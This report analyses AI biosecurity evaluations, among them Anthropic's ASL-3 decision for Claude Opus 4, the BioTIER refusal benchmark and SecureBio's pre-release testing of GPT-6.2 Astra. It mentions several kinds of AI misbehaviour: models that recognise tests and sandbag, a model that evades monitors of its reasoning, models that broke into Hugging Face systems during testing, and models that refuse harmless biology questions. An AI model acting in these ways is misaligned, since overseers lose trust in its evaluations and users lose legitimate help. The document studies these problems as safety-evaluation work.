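Active Site's laboratory trial had not yet begun when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. To decide how to protect the model, Anthropic had to rely on benchmarks, expert opinion and a small trial in which people wrote plans. This evidence neither showed nor ruled out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, so Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time.

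### What Anthropic had to rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and ties each one to a level of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to acquire, make or use CBRN weapons.

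In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic says it measures success against what people could achieve with 2023 tools. This baseline stays the same from one release to the next, unlike the one Meta used when it compared Code World Model with other recent models.

When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that its policy requires stricter protections unless the company has established that a model is far enough below a threshold. The announcement nevertheless presents the ASL-3 protections as a precaution that the policy merely allows. This is a little confusing, because Anthropic could not establish that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, so the policy required the protections. The system card also lists them as "required".

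The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways past the classifiers, and it could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but Anthropic said it might switch them off if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

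### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic divides its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is harder, and a model that passes it has probably crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human participants and are much more difficult to run.

The table shows the main tests with published results. Claude Sonnet 4 is a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time without ASL-3 protections.

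| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with novices | Up to 2.8×: acceptable risk; 5× or more: significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50%: rule out; above 80%: rule in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Expert level on 27 | 17 | 17 |
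| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Not reached |

Claude Opus 4 passed a rule-in threshold on only one test, the first virology task, and that score was the best of five attempts. Counting the best attempt is cautious when the aim is to rule out danger, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of danger. Anthropic made this point about a set of "creative biology" questions. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on them but scored 0.81 when only the best of 30 answers counted. Anthropic preferred the average because a malicious user would not know which answer was right.

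Some of the other bars were not very informative. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so Claude Opus 4 passing it revealed nothing new. Anthropic therefore called the test saturated. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model was then only 43.8%. Both have a point, because a test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before it stops distinguishing between models. On LAB-Bench, Claude Opus 4 fell below the bar only on FigQA, which tests the reading of scientific figures, and weakness at that is little evidence that a model couldn't help someone make weapons.

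Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models. They reported that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon, but found that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". These impressions are hard to check, but they seem to have influenced the decision, since the scores alone support different conclusions.

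Anthropic was more confident that Claude Opus 4 fell below the threshold for ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns substantial help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. An expert in bioengineering and biosecurity found the model about as capable at designing novel threats as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was well below that threshold.

All the tests in the table concern biology. To concentrate on biology, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gave the company only high-level results.

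### A threshold of 125%

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% (± 13), the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Claude Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic defines "total uplift" as a group's score divided by the internet group's score, which gives 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 when calculated from the unrounded scores.

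Ho and Berg noticed that the level Anthropic associated with significant additional risk, five times 25%, is 125%. No group could have reached that level if scores can't exceed 100%, but the card does not give the range of possible scores.

Anthropic gives a second version of the same bar, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. Ho and Berg suggest this formula:

raw uplift = (score with AI − score without AI) / score with AI

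This equals 1 − 1/(total uplift), so a total uplift of 5 gives exactly 0.8. The match makes their reading very plausible, but it also means the second version adds no information. The simple difference between the scores would be a more natural definition, but with a control score of 25%, it would put the threshold at 105%, which has the same problem.

Suppose the scale does stop at 100%. The highest possible uplift over this control group would then be 4, and an uplift of 5 would require a control group that scored 20% or less. Anthropic may have set the bar of 5 before it knew how well the control group would do. The lower bar of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which was achievable. The trial could not have shown that a model was dangerous, although it could have cleared one. That would matter little for a decision about ruling out danger, but it could mislead readers. An uplift of 2.53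 looks like half of the alarming level, when it might be close to two thirds of the maximum the trial could record.

A second puzzle is that 2.53 is below 2.8, the level Anthropic considered acceptable, yet the company wrote that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3. Random variation is a good reason for this. Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't define the ± figures. Even if they are standard deviations, the reading that makes the result most precise, groups of nine people would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Claude Opus 4, which extends well past 2.8. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4 would end at about 2.5, which fits the decision to treat the two models differently. If the ± figures are instead 95% intervals, Claude Sonnet 4's range also extends past 2.8, and the trial alone would not be enough to rule out ASL-3 for that model.

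Anthropic does not mention sampling error in its explanation. It describes written trials as much weaker proxies for real-world scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. All the participants made critical errors in their plans. Both points suggest that the trial overstates the danger, so Anthropic's decision was cautious in more than one way.

### Omissions that protect and omissions that prevent checking

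Anthropic had good reason not to publish the rubric. It covers the main steps in acquiring a biological weapon, so anyone planning an attack could use it as a checklist. A list of the critical errors in participants' plans would be dangerous for the same reason. Anthropic also withholds details of the threats it considers most serious, because naming them might encourage someone to attempt them.

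Knowing whether the scoring scale tops out at 100% or 200% would not help an attacker, but it would let readers judge whether the bar of 5 was meaningful. The same is true of the meaning of the ± figures, the exact size of each group and the participants' qualifications. More generally, Ho and Berg say that developers' reports often leave out how testers elicited a model's best performance, or who took part in red-teaming. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, but doubt that information hazards explain all of it.

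The origin of the figures 2.8 and 5 is harder to disclose. Anthropic says they come from a threat analysis, and publishing it in full might reveal which obstacles matter most to an attacker. But the company could probably describe its reasoning in general terms, including how much additional risk it considers acceptable and how it converts a score on a written plan into a probability of success. Without this, outsiders can't check the judgement that 2.8 is safe, even though they can check the division.

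Anthropic shares its complete assessment with the outside organisations that test its models. This is a reasonable compromise for hazardous details, since someone other than the developer can check them, but it is a poor substitute for publishing the harmless ones in the card, where any statistician could check them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared the reports on Claude 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a framework for reporting such tests. A shared checklist like this makes missing details easier to notice.

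### Eight developers in June 2025

About three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4, Ho and Berg examined the latest model reports from eight developers. They used "benchmark" fairly narrowly, to mean closed questions that a computer can grade.

| Developer and model | Biological tests described | Benchmarks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 4 | 2 (50%) |
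| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Testing mentioned, few details | – |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | None found | – |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each used four benchmarks, but benchmarks make up a much larger percentage of Google DeepMind's tests because it added only one other test, which had open answers. Anthropic also reported uplift trials, expert red-teaming and long tasks. OpenAI reported so few tests that reclassifying one would change its benchmark share by 25 percentage points.

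Anthropic's report on biological risk grew from several paragraphs for Claude 3 to more than ten pages for Claude 4, about 15 months later, but OpenAI's section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. None of the other developers gave clear risk thresholds for individual tests, so Anthropic's confusing threshold of 5 drew criticism partly because Anthropic had published one.

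The review found no information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any biological testing. xAI had written only that it had "examined utilizing" four tests. These developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

Even the published results were hard to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their first serious threshold in similar terms, as meaningful help for people with modest resources and some scientific training. But each company mostly applied its own private tests to its own models, so outsiders couldn't tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute could fill this gap, but they published results less often and did not always name the models. Ho and Berg consider outside testers more trustworthy in principle, because a developer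 that finds a dangerous capability creates extra work and delay for itself.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Most of the tests left out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. However, the results made such help plausible, and Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic that it could not rule out the danger. Such evidence can justify a filter even if it is too weak to show that a model is dangerous.

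OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence. It was the first product OpenAI had given that rating, according to Fortune (2025).

### Should a test be hard enough to prove danger?

Righetti had argued in 2024, before Active Site's trial, that tests of this kind were leading companies into a trap, in which a model's failure is reassuring at every stage but a pass only leads to a harder test. He imagines the head of an AI company whose model does well on a difficult biology exam. Critics reply that the exam only tests knowledge, so experts write a test of troubleshooting. When a later model passes that, critics say that a novice might not know what to ask. If the model then helps novices in a laboratory, people can still object that the tasks were too easy.

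Righetti worries that models could pass every available test before anyone has evidence strong enough to justify expensive measures, such as pausing development or keeping a model's weights secret. If the models were dangerous, decision-makers would have no convincing way to find out. He therefore proposes agreeing in advance on a test so realistic that a pass would clearly justify action. His example is a randomised trial in which non-experts have three months, a budget and a basic laboratory to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, some with AI and some with only the internet.

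People would have to agree on what counts as a pass, as well as on the test itself. Righetti asks whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough, or whether it would take 50%. People would also have to decide what to do if both groups did well. That would be worrying, but it would suggest that AI was adding little, so safeguards on models would not remove the danger.

Easier tests are useful because they can clear a model quickly and cheaply. If a model can't answer basic questions about laboratory work, a developer can conclude that it would be a poor guide without running a trial that costs millions. Success on a very hard test would be more impressive, but a lack of difference is hard to interpret when few people succeed at all. Active Site's trial, which resembled Righetti's proposal in several ways, found no difference with AI help, but so few people completed the core tasks that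 the result could not exclude a doubling of their chances of doing so.

The kind of test a developer needs depends largely on what it will do when the evidence is unclear. A developer that will act only on proof of danger needs Righetti's hard tests. Easy tests can be enough for one that will apply safeguards unless a model is clearly safe, because a model that does well on them can no longer be considered clearly safe. Anthropic followed the second rule in 2025, so Righetti's fear that companies would dismiss ambiguous results did not come true in that case. But Anthropic added filters and security rather than cancelling the release. Righetti is probably right that scores like those of Claude Opus 4 would persuade few people to support a measure as costly as cancellation.

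### What developers report in late 2026

Anthropic has since gone from being unable to rule out that its models could help novices to assuming or affirming that they can. It now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It also treats Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and applies ASL-3 protections to it.

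The difficult decision is therefore now about experts, and the evidence has changed to match. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants believed they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how novel its ideas were.

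These estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Eighteen months earlier, Ho and Berg could at least ask whether 125% was possible, but readers now don't know whether a feasibility score of 5 would change the decision or only an 8.

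This vagueness may be partly deliberate. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, describes a February 2026 policy revision that shifted emphasis from rule-in and rule-out thresholds to an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can account for conflicting results, as Anthropic in effect did for Claude Opus 4, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports covering its models as a group. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on what the company redacts and on a change to its threshold for novel weapons.

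OpenAI now reports much more than it did for o3. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 is rated High for biological and chemical capability, and the model's card has 16 pages on biology, going by Turner's page numbers. OpenAI separates the tests it uses to assess High capability from those for Critical, the next level, and from tests that are only informative, so readers can see which results could affect the decision. In one of the exploratory tests, Bio-Probe, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments by seven academics. The experiments are unpublished, so it can't have memorised the results from papers.

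Chemistry still gets less attention than biology. In the October 2026 addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and judging by their names, all eight are about biology.

Two other developers in Ho and Berg's review have also become more open. xAI, for which they found nothing, now publishes biology and chemistry results in its system cards. Meta, which had barely described its testing of Llama 4, published detailed results for Code World Model. The AI Index tables show no WMDP results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 or for DeepSeek-V3.2, but they would not include any private tests. The review's findings on Mistral and Alibaba describe the situation in June 2025 and may be out of date.

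Besides test reports, developers publish safety frameworks, which set out what they promise to do about the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

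The scores measure written commitments, so a company's score may not reflect how well it tests. They are most relevant to unexplained thresholds. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no explanation of how to measure them. Several developers also judge risk relative to their competitors, as Meta did for Code World Model. Stelling and colleagues warn that this practice could lower standards across the industry.

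The law may not fix this soon. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to make them vague enough that violations are hard to prove. A company that ignores an uplift result of 3 has clearly broken a commitment to act at 2.8, but it could more easily argue that it hasn't broken a commitment to act on "significant" uplift.

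## The independent test of GPT-6.2 Astra before release

Vague commitments matter less if someone outside the company tests the model and can publish the results. SecureBio did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects. SecureBio found that an early version had almost entirely lost one of its two layers of protection against a type of high-risk request, and OpenAI restored that layer before release.

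SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The schedule left enough time for OpenAI to correct a problem and for SecureBio to test the correction. SecureBio published its own account on 2 December, so the model's first users could not consult it.

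OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. It ran knowledge tests, two agentic tests and a refusal benchmark called BioTIER. Its virologists also questioned the model by hand to assess its knowledge and how readily it answered high-risk questions.

### Why the safeguards had to come off

OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse some biology requests, and classifiers outside the model block hazardous biology. If a classifier blocks a request, testers don't learn whether the model would have refused it.

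SecureBio therefore tested several versions of the same model. One had the classifiers switched off, so testers could see what the model itself refused. A "railfree" version had neither the biological classifiers nor the model's biological refusals, and was the best guide to what someone could obtain after getting past both. Others had the full safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public product.

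In every assessment, SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model without filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability in a similar way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results with the cyber safeguards disabled and warns that these results do not reflect performance in public use.

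The same warning applies to SecureBio's knowledge scores, which leave out refused questions. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets six of the other ten right. Its corrected score is 60%, but its user has received only six correct answers. The share of all questions that a user gets answered correctly is

correct answers per question asked = corrected score × (1 − refusal rate)

which here is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. The corrected score is the better guide to the danger if safeguards fail, and the lower figure is the better guide to what an ordinary user gets.

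Leaving out refusals does not seem to have distorted the scores much here, unlike with Claude Opus 4, which refused most of one test. The four pre-release versions that SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test.

### Little overall change in capability

GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World-Class Biology. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biological ability. The model still far exceeded the median expert on these tests, so the small declines are little reason to relax the safeguards.

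In an agentic test called ReproBAIT, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that described them. The railfree version scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, and in some cases it outperformed the published results. This is impressive, although the model had the papers to work from and did not have to invent the tools. The skill is also useful to any computational biologist, so the result is a less direct sign of danger than a high score on a task chosen for its potential for misuse.

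The other agentic test, Advanced Screening Evasion, is closer to misuse and covers the same subject as ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, and the railfree version of GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%.

OpenAI's own results were similarly mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reads the system card as showing slightly lower scores on the tests for OpenAI's High threshold and slight progress on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating for biology, but says he is not so confident about this.

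### The early version that rarely refused

Advanced Screening Evasion also tests safeguards, because a well-protected model should refuse to attempt it. The table shows how often each version refused.

| Version | Classifiers | Model's own refusals | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, for comparison | Off | On | 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, early version | Off | On | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, updated version | Off | On | 100 |
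| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | Off | Removed | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three production versions | On | On | 100 |

On this test, the early version behaved almost as if it had no safety training. Earlier pre-release models in the same configuration had refused every request, so the drop in refusals was obvious. SecureBio could spot it within four days largely because it already had the test and the earlier results.

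The 2.1% figure slightly overstates how much harmful help the model gave, because in some cases the model replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and continued to help. SecureBio accepts that this substitution can reduce the direct risk, but warns that the help might still apply to harmful inputs.

Classifiers blocked every request to the production versions throughout the assessment. They would therefore probably have blocked an ordinary user who made the same requests, even with the early model. SecureBio still considered this its most consequential finding, because users may get past classifiers and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

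A hypothetical example shows how much protection the lost layer could provide. Suppose that classifiers miss one in 100 requests of this kind. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 would reach the model. A model that refused 2.1% of those would help with about 98, while one that refused them all would help with none. Refusing them all is an optimistic assumption, since wording that gets past a classifier may also get past the model's refusals.

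OpenAI supplied the corrected version within a week of receiving the preliminary findings. Its perfect score is good evidence that the company fixed the behaviour on this test, but weaker evidence that it fixed the cause, because a quick correction might cover requests that resemble those in the report and miss others. Even for similar requests, a model that refuses all of 100 independent requests could have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

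The system card also mentions a problem with refusals. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI noticed that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the model's boundaries for high-risk requests. This problem may be separate from SecureBio's finding, which did not depend on a jailbreak.

### OpenAI's exploratory biology tests

SecureBio's tests mostly cover abilities that experts already know to be worrying. OpenAI also tested more open-ended scientific work, but in its system card it treats those tests as informative only.

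Turner quotes the card's descriptions of several of the tests. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and implement new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is or how a gene is regulated. OpenAI grades the accuracy of the method's predictions separately from its novelty, so a model can't do well by copying a standard method or by proposing an original one that fails. OpenAI runs the test because it thinks scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate, which a test built around known dangers would miss.

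In Bio-Probe, the test based on unpublished experiments, the model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a given hypothesis. The test has only 21 results, so only a large improvement between models would be convincing. If each result were a simple yes or no, someone answering by coin toss would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory test on harmless organisms covers several weeks of work. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance after the start. Because the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, a strong result would be better evidence about automated research at a wealthy institution than about an amateur in a garage. As with AISLE, it might also overstate what the model could do with real equipment.

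These tests address a real weakness of fixed question sets. OpenAI has not made any decision depend on their results, which is reasonable for new tests but means that even a very high score would not oblige the company to do anything.

### BioTIER's two scores

SecureBio designed BioTIER to measure excessive caution as well as failures to refuse. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review.

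| Tier | Prompts | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: useful research with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Answer only verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, some of them close to risky topics | 144 | Answer everyone |

A model's refuse score is the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it refuses. Its permit score is the share of the other 144 that it answers. A block by the developer's filter counts as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models vote on whether the response contains what the user asked for. A substantive answer with a warning counts as an answer, and a vague reply about a related subject counts as a refusal.

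*BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most permit scores were above 98%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refuse score, answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts. Most of its unnecessary refusals concerned topics near the boundary, so the model was still useful for general biology but might have frustrated virologists.

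The refuse score combines two tiers that call for different policies. A model that refused every top-tier prompt and answered every middle-tier one would score 249/398, or 63%, and might suit verified researchers well. A model that refused 63% of the prompts in each tier would get the same score but be much worse. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, but these totals alone don't show how its refusals were split between the two tiers.

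Results by topic are more informative. On one topic in the top tier, most of the 52 models answered every prompt. That topic also accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four strictest models answered but should have refused. SecureBio did not name the topic because doing so would tell malicious users where safeguards are weakest. Developers can request access to BioTIER to check their own models for this gap.

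BioTIER uses single messages in one language, without jailbreaks, so a high refuse score is weak evidence about how a model would respond to a user who kept trying. Gray Swan's tests are meant to measure that. BioTIER also doesn't grade the quality of the answers, so a low score shows that a model is willing to answer, but the answers might be wrong.

The most permissive model answered 95.2% of the hazardous prompts, so one company's strict refusals do not stop people from getting some answer elsewhere. They may still stop people from getting a good answer, because a model as knowledgeable as GPT-6.2 Astra could give much more useful answers than a weaker competitor. This is a good reason to guard it closely even if the competitor has few safeguards.

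### Refusals change after release

In July 2026, SecureBio reran BioTIER on four models it had tested in May, and the refuse scores of three had changed by more than ten points. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the regular testing that followed and two more cases.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused (%) | Benign prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
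| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5 → 73.5 | Nearly unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2 → 52.3 | Nearly unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2 → 68.0 | Nearly unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9 → 95.0 | Nearly unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5 → about 80 | Slightly higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99, nearly unchanged | 37.3 → 56.7 |

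Changes this large are unlikely to be random variation, especially since the study ran each prompt ten times. In May, every refusal by Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the model itself, but by July almost all came from an external filter, so Google had probably added a filter or made one stricter. SecureBio also traces the changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 to filters. Anthropic has said that it was reducing false alarms in its classifiers, which fits with Claude Opus 5.5 answering more harmless questions.

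Some of these changes were improvements. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused many more hazardous prompts while still answering almost as many harmless ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 became more useful without becoming noticeably less strict. But a system card describes safeguards at or shortly before launch, so its figures may be out of date for a user who reads it months later.

For the same reason, SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra describe the versions it tested by 13 November. The knowledge scores should hold for as long as OpenAI serves the same model, because adjusting a filter doesn't change the model's knowledge, but the refusal rates could change the next day. Repeated public testing is a fairly cheap way to notice such a change, and unlike pre-release testing, it doesn't require a developer to grant special access.

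### Time, access and cost

SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, which is more time than some evaluators get. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some evaluators have had their time before a release cut from weeks to, in some cases, days. In April, SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 only from the 2nd to the 9th. The longer period for GPT-6.2 Astra made a retest possible, but one assessment does not show that conditions have improved generally.

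Evaluators also told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. The limit can seriously slow even simple tests. Running all of BioTIER's prompts ten times takes 5,420 responses. At a hypothetical ten responses a minute, that would take about nine hours for one version of a model and more than two days for six. Agentic tests take much longer per task, so a tester with limited access may have to drop them or run them too few times to get a reliable score.

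Costs are rising because longer tests use more computing power. In an extreme case that Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models, described to Axios, a client wanted a benchmark based on serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have been bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Biology has no close equivalent to that market, but its most informative tests are also expensive, as Active Site's laboratory trial showed.

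Some evaluators want outside testing to begin earlier, during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Shortly before the Axios report, OpenAI models had autonomously broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. Hobbhahn's argument is strong for harm that a model causes on its own. Earlier testing is less urgent for biological misuse by members of the public, who generally can't use a model until its release, although it would give developers more time to fix the problems testers find.

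### Models that recognise tests

More time and better access would not solve every problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it (sandbagging) or behave more cautiously than it would with a real user.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, so Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging on the biology tests. The model's lower scores on two of SecureBio's knowledge tests could reflect sandbagging or ordinary changes between models, but its scores on two other tests rose. No result from SecureBio's assessment points specifically to sandbagging.

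Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's refusal score. The model might refuse because its answer will be checked, or help because nobody will use the answer. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused on the screening test, so if it recognised the test, that did not make it cautious. The corrected version's perfect score is harder to interpret, because a model that had learned to refuse only in obvious tests would get the same result.

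Testers can check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognises a test. But OpenAI also reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of this reasoning. SecureBio's holdout tasks don't prevent a model from recognising a test either, because a new question can still look like one.

### Dependence on goodwill

Developers usually decide whether an outside organisation may test an unreleased model. Axios quotes Chan as saying, "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limited access. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, says in a report that outside assessments can add independence and expertise, but it recommends them only "where appropriate".

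SecureBio tries to protect its independence with published rules. According to SecureBio, it sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but it never accepts money that depends on the results, and it discloses any funding. Developers see its report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio can also decline an assessment if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

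Many of these rules come from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside assessments. The standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and protection of sensitive information. SecureBio reviewed its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1. The review makes omissions easier to spot, although SecureBio conducted it itself and helped write the standard. AISI reports that an international network of government institutes has also completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators.

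Such standards can make an assessment more trustworthy, but they don't oblige a company to allow one. Evaluators also still have an interest in being invited back. SecureBio published its main finding even though it was unflattering to OpenAI, which is a good sign, but it would be much harder to detect evaluators who soften their conclusions to keep their access.

Anthropic and OpenAI have started to offer some evaluators a more permanent role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors that will work inside the company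 within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors should have less trouble with short deadlines and shared connections, and they can examine a model before it is ready for release. But the companies still choose them and set the terms. SecureBio is not on either list, so these arrangements do not guarantee specialist biology testing.

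Reuters (December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, under the voluntary White House accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they have a common standard. Auditors could also check only whether a company followed its own procedures, without testing the model themselves. That kind of audit would catch a company that skipped its biology tests, but it would probably have missed the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused.
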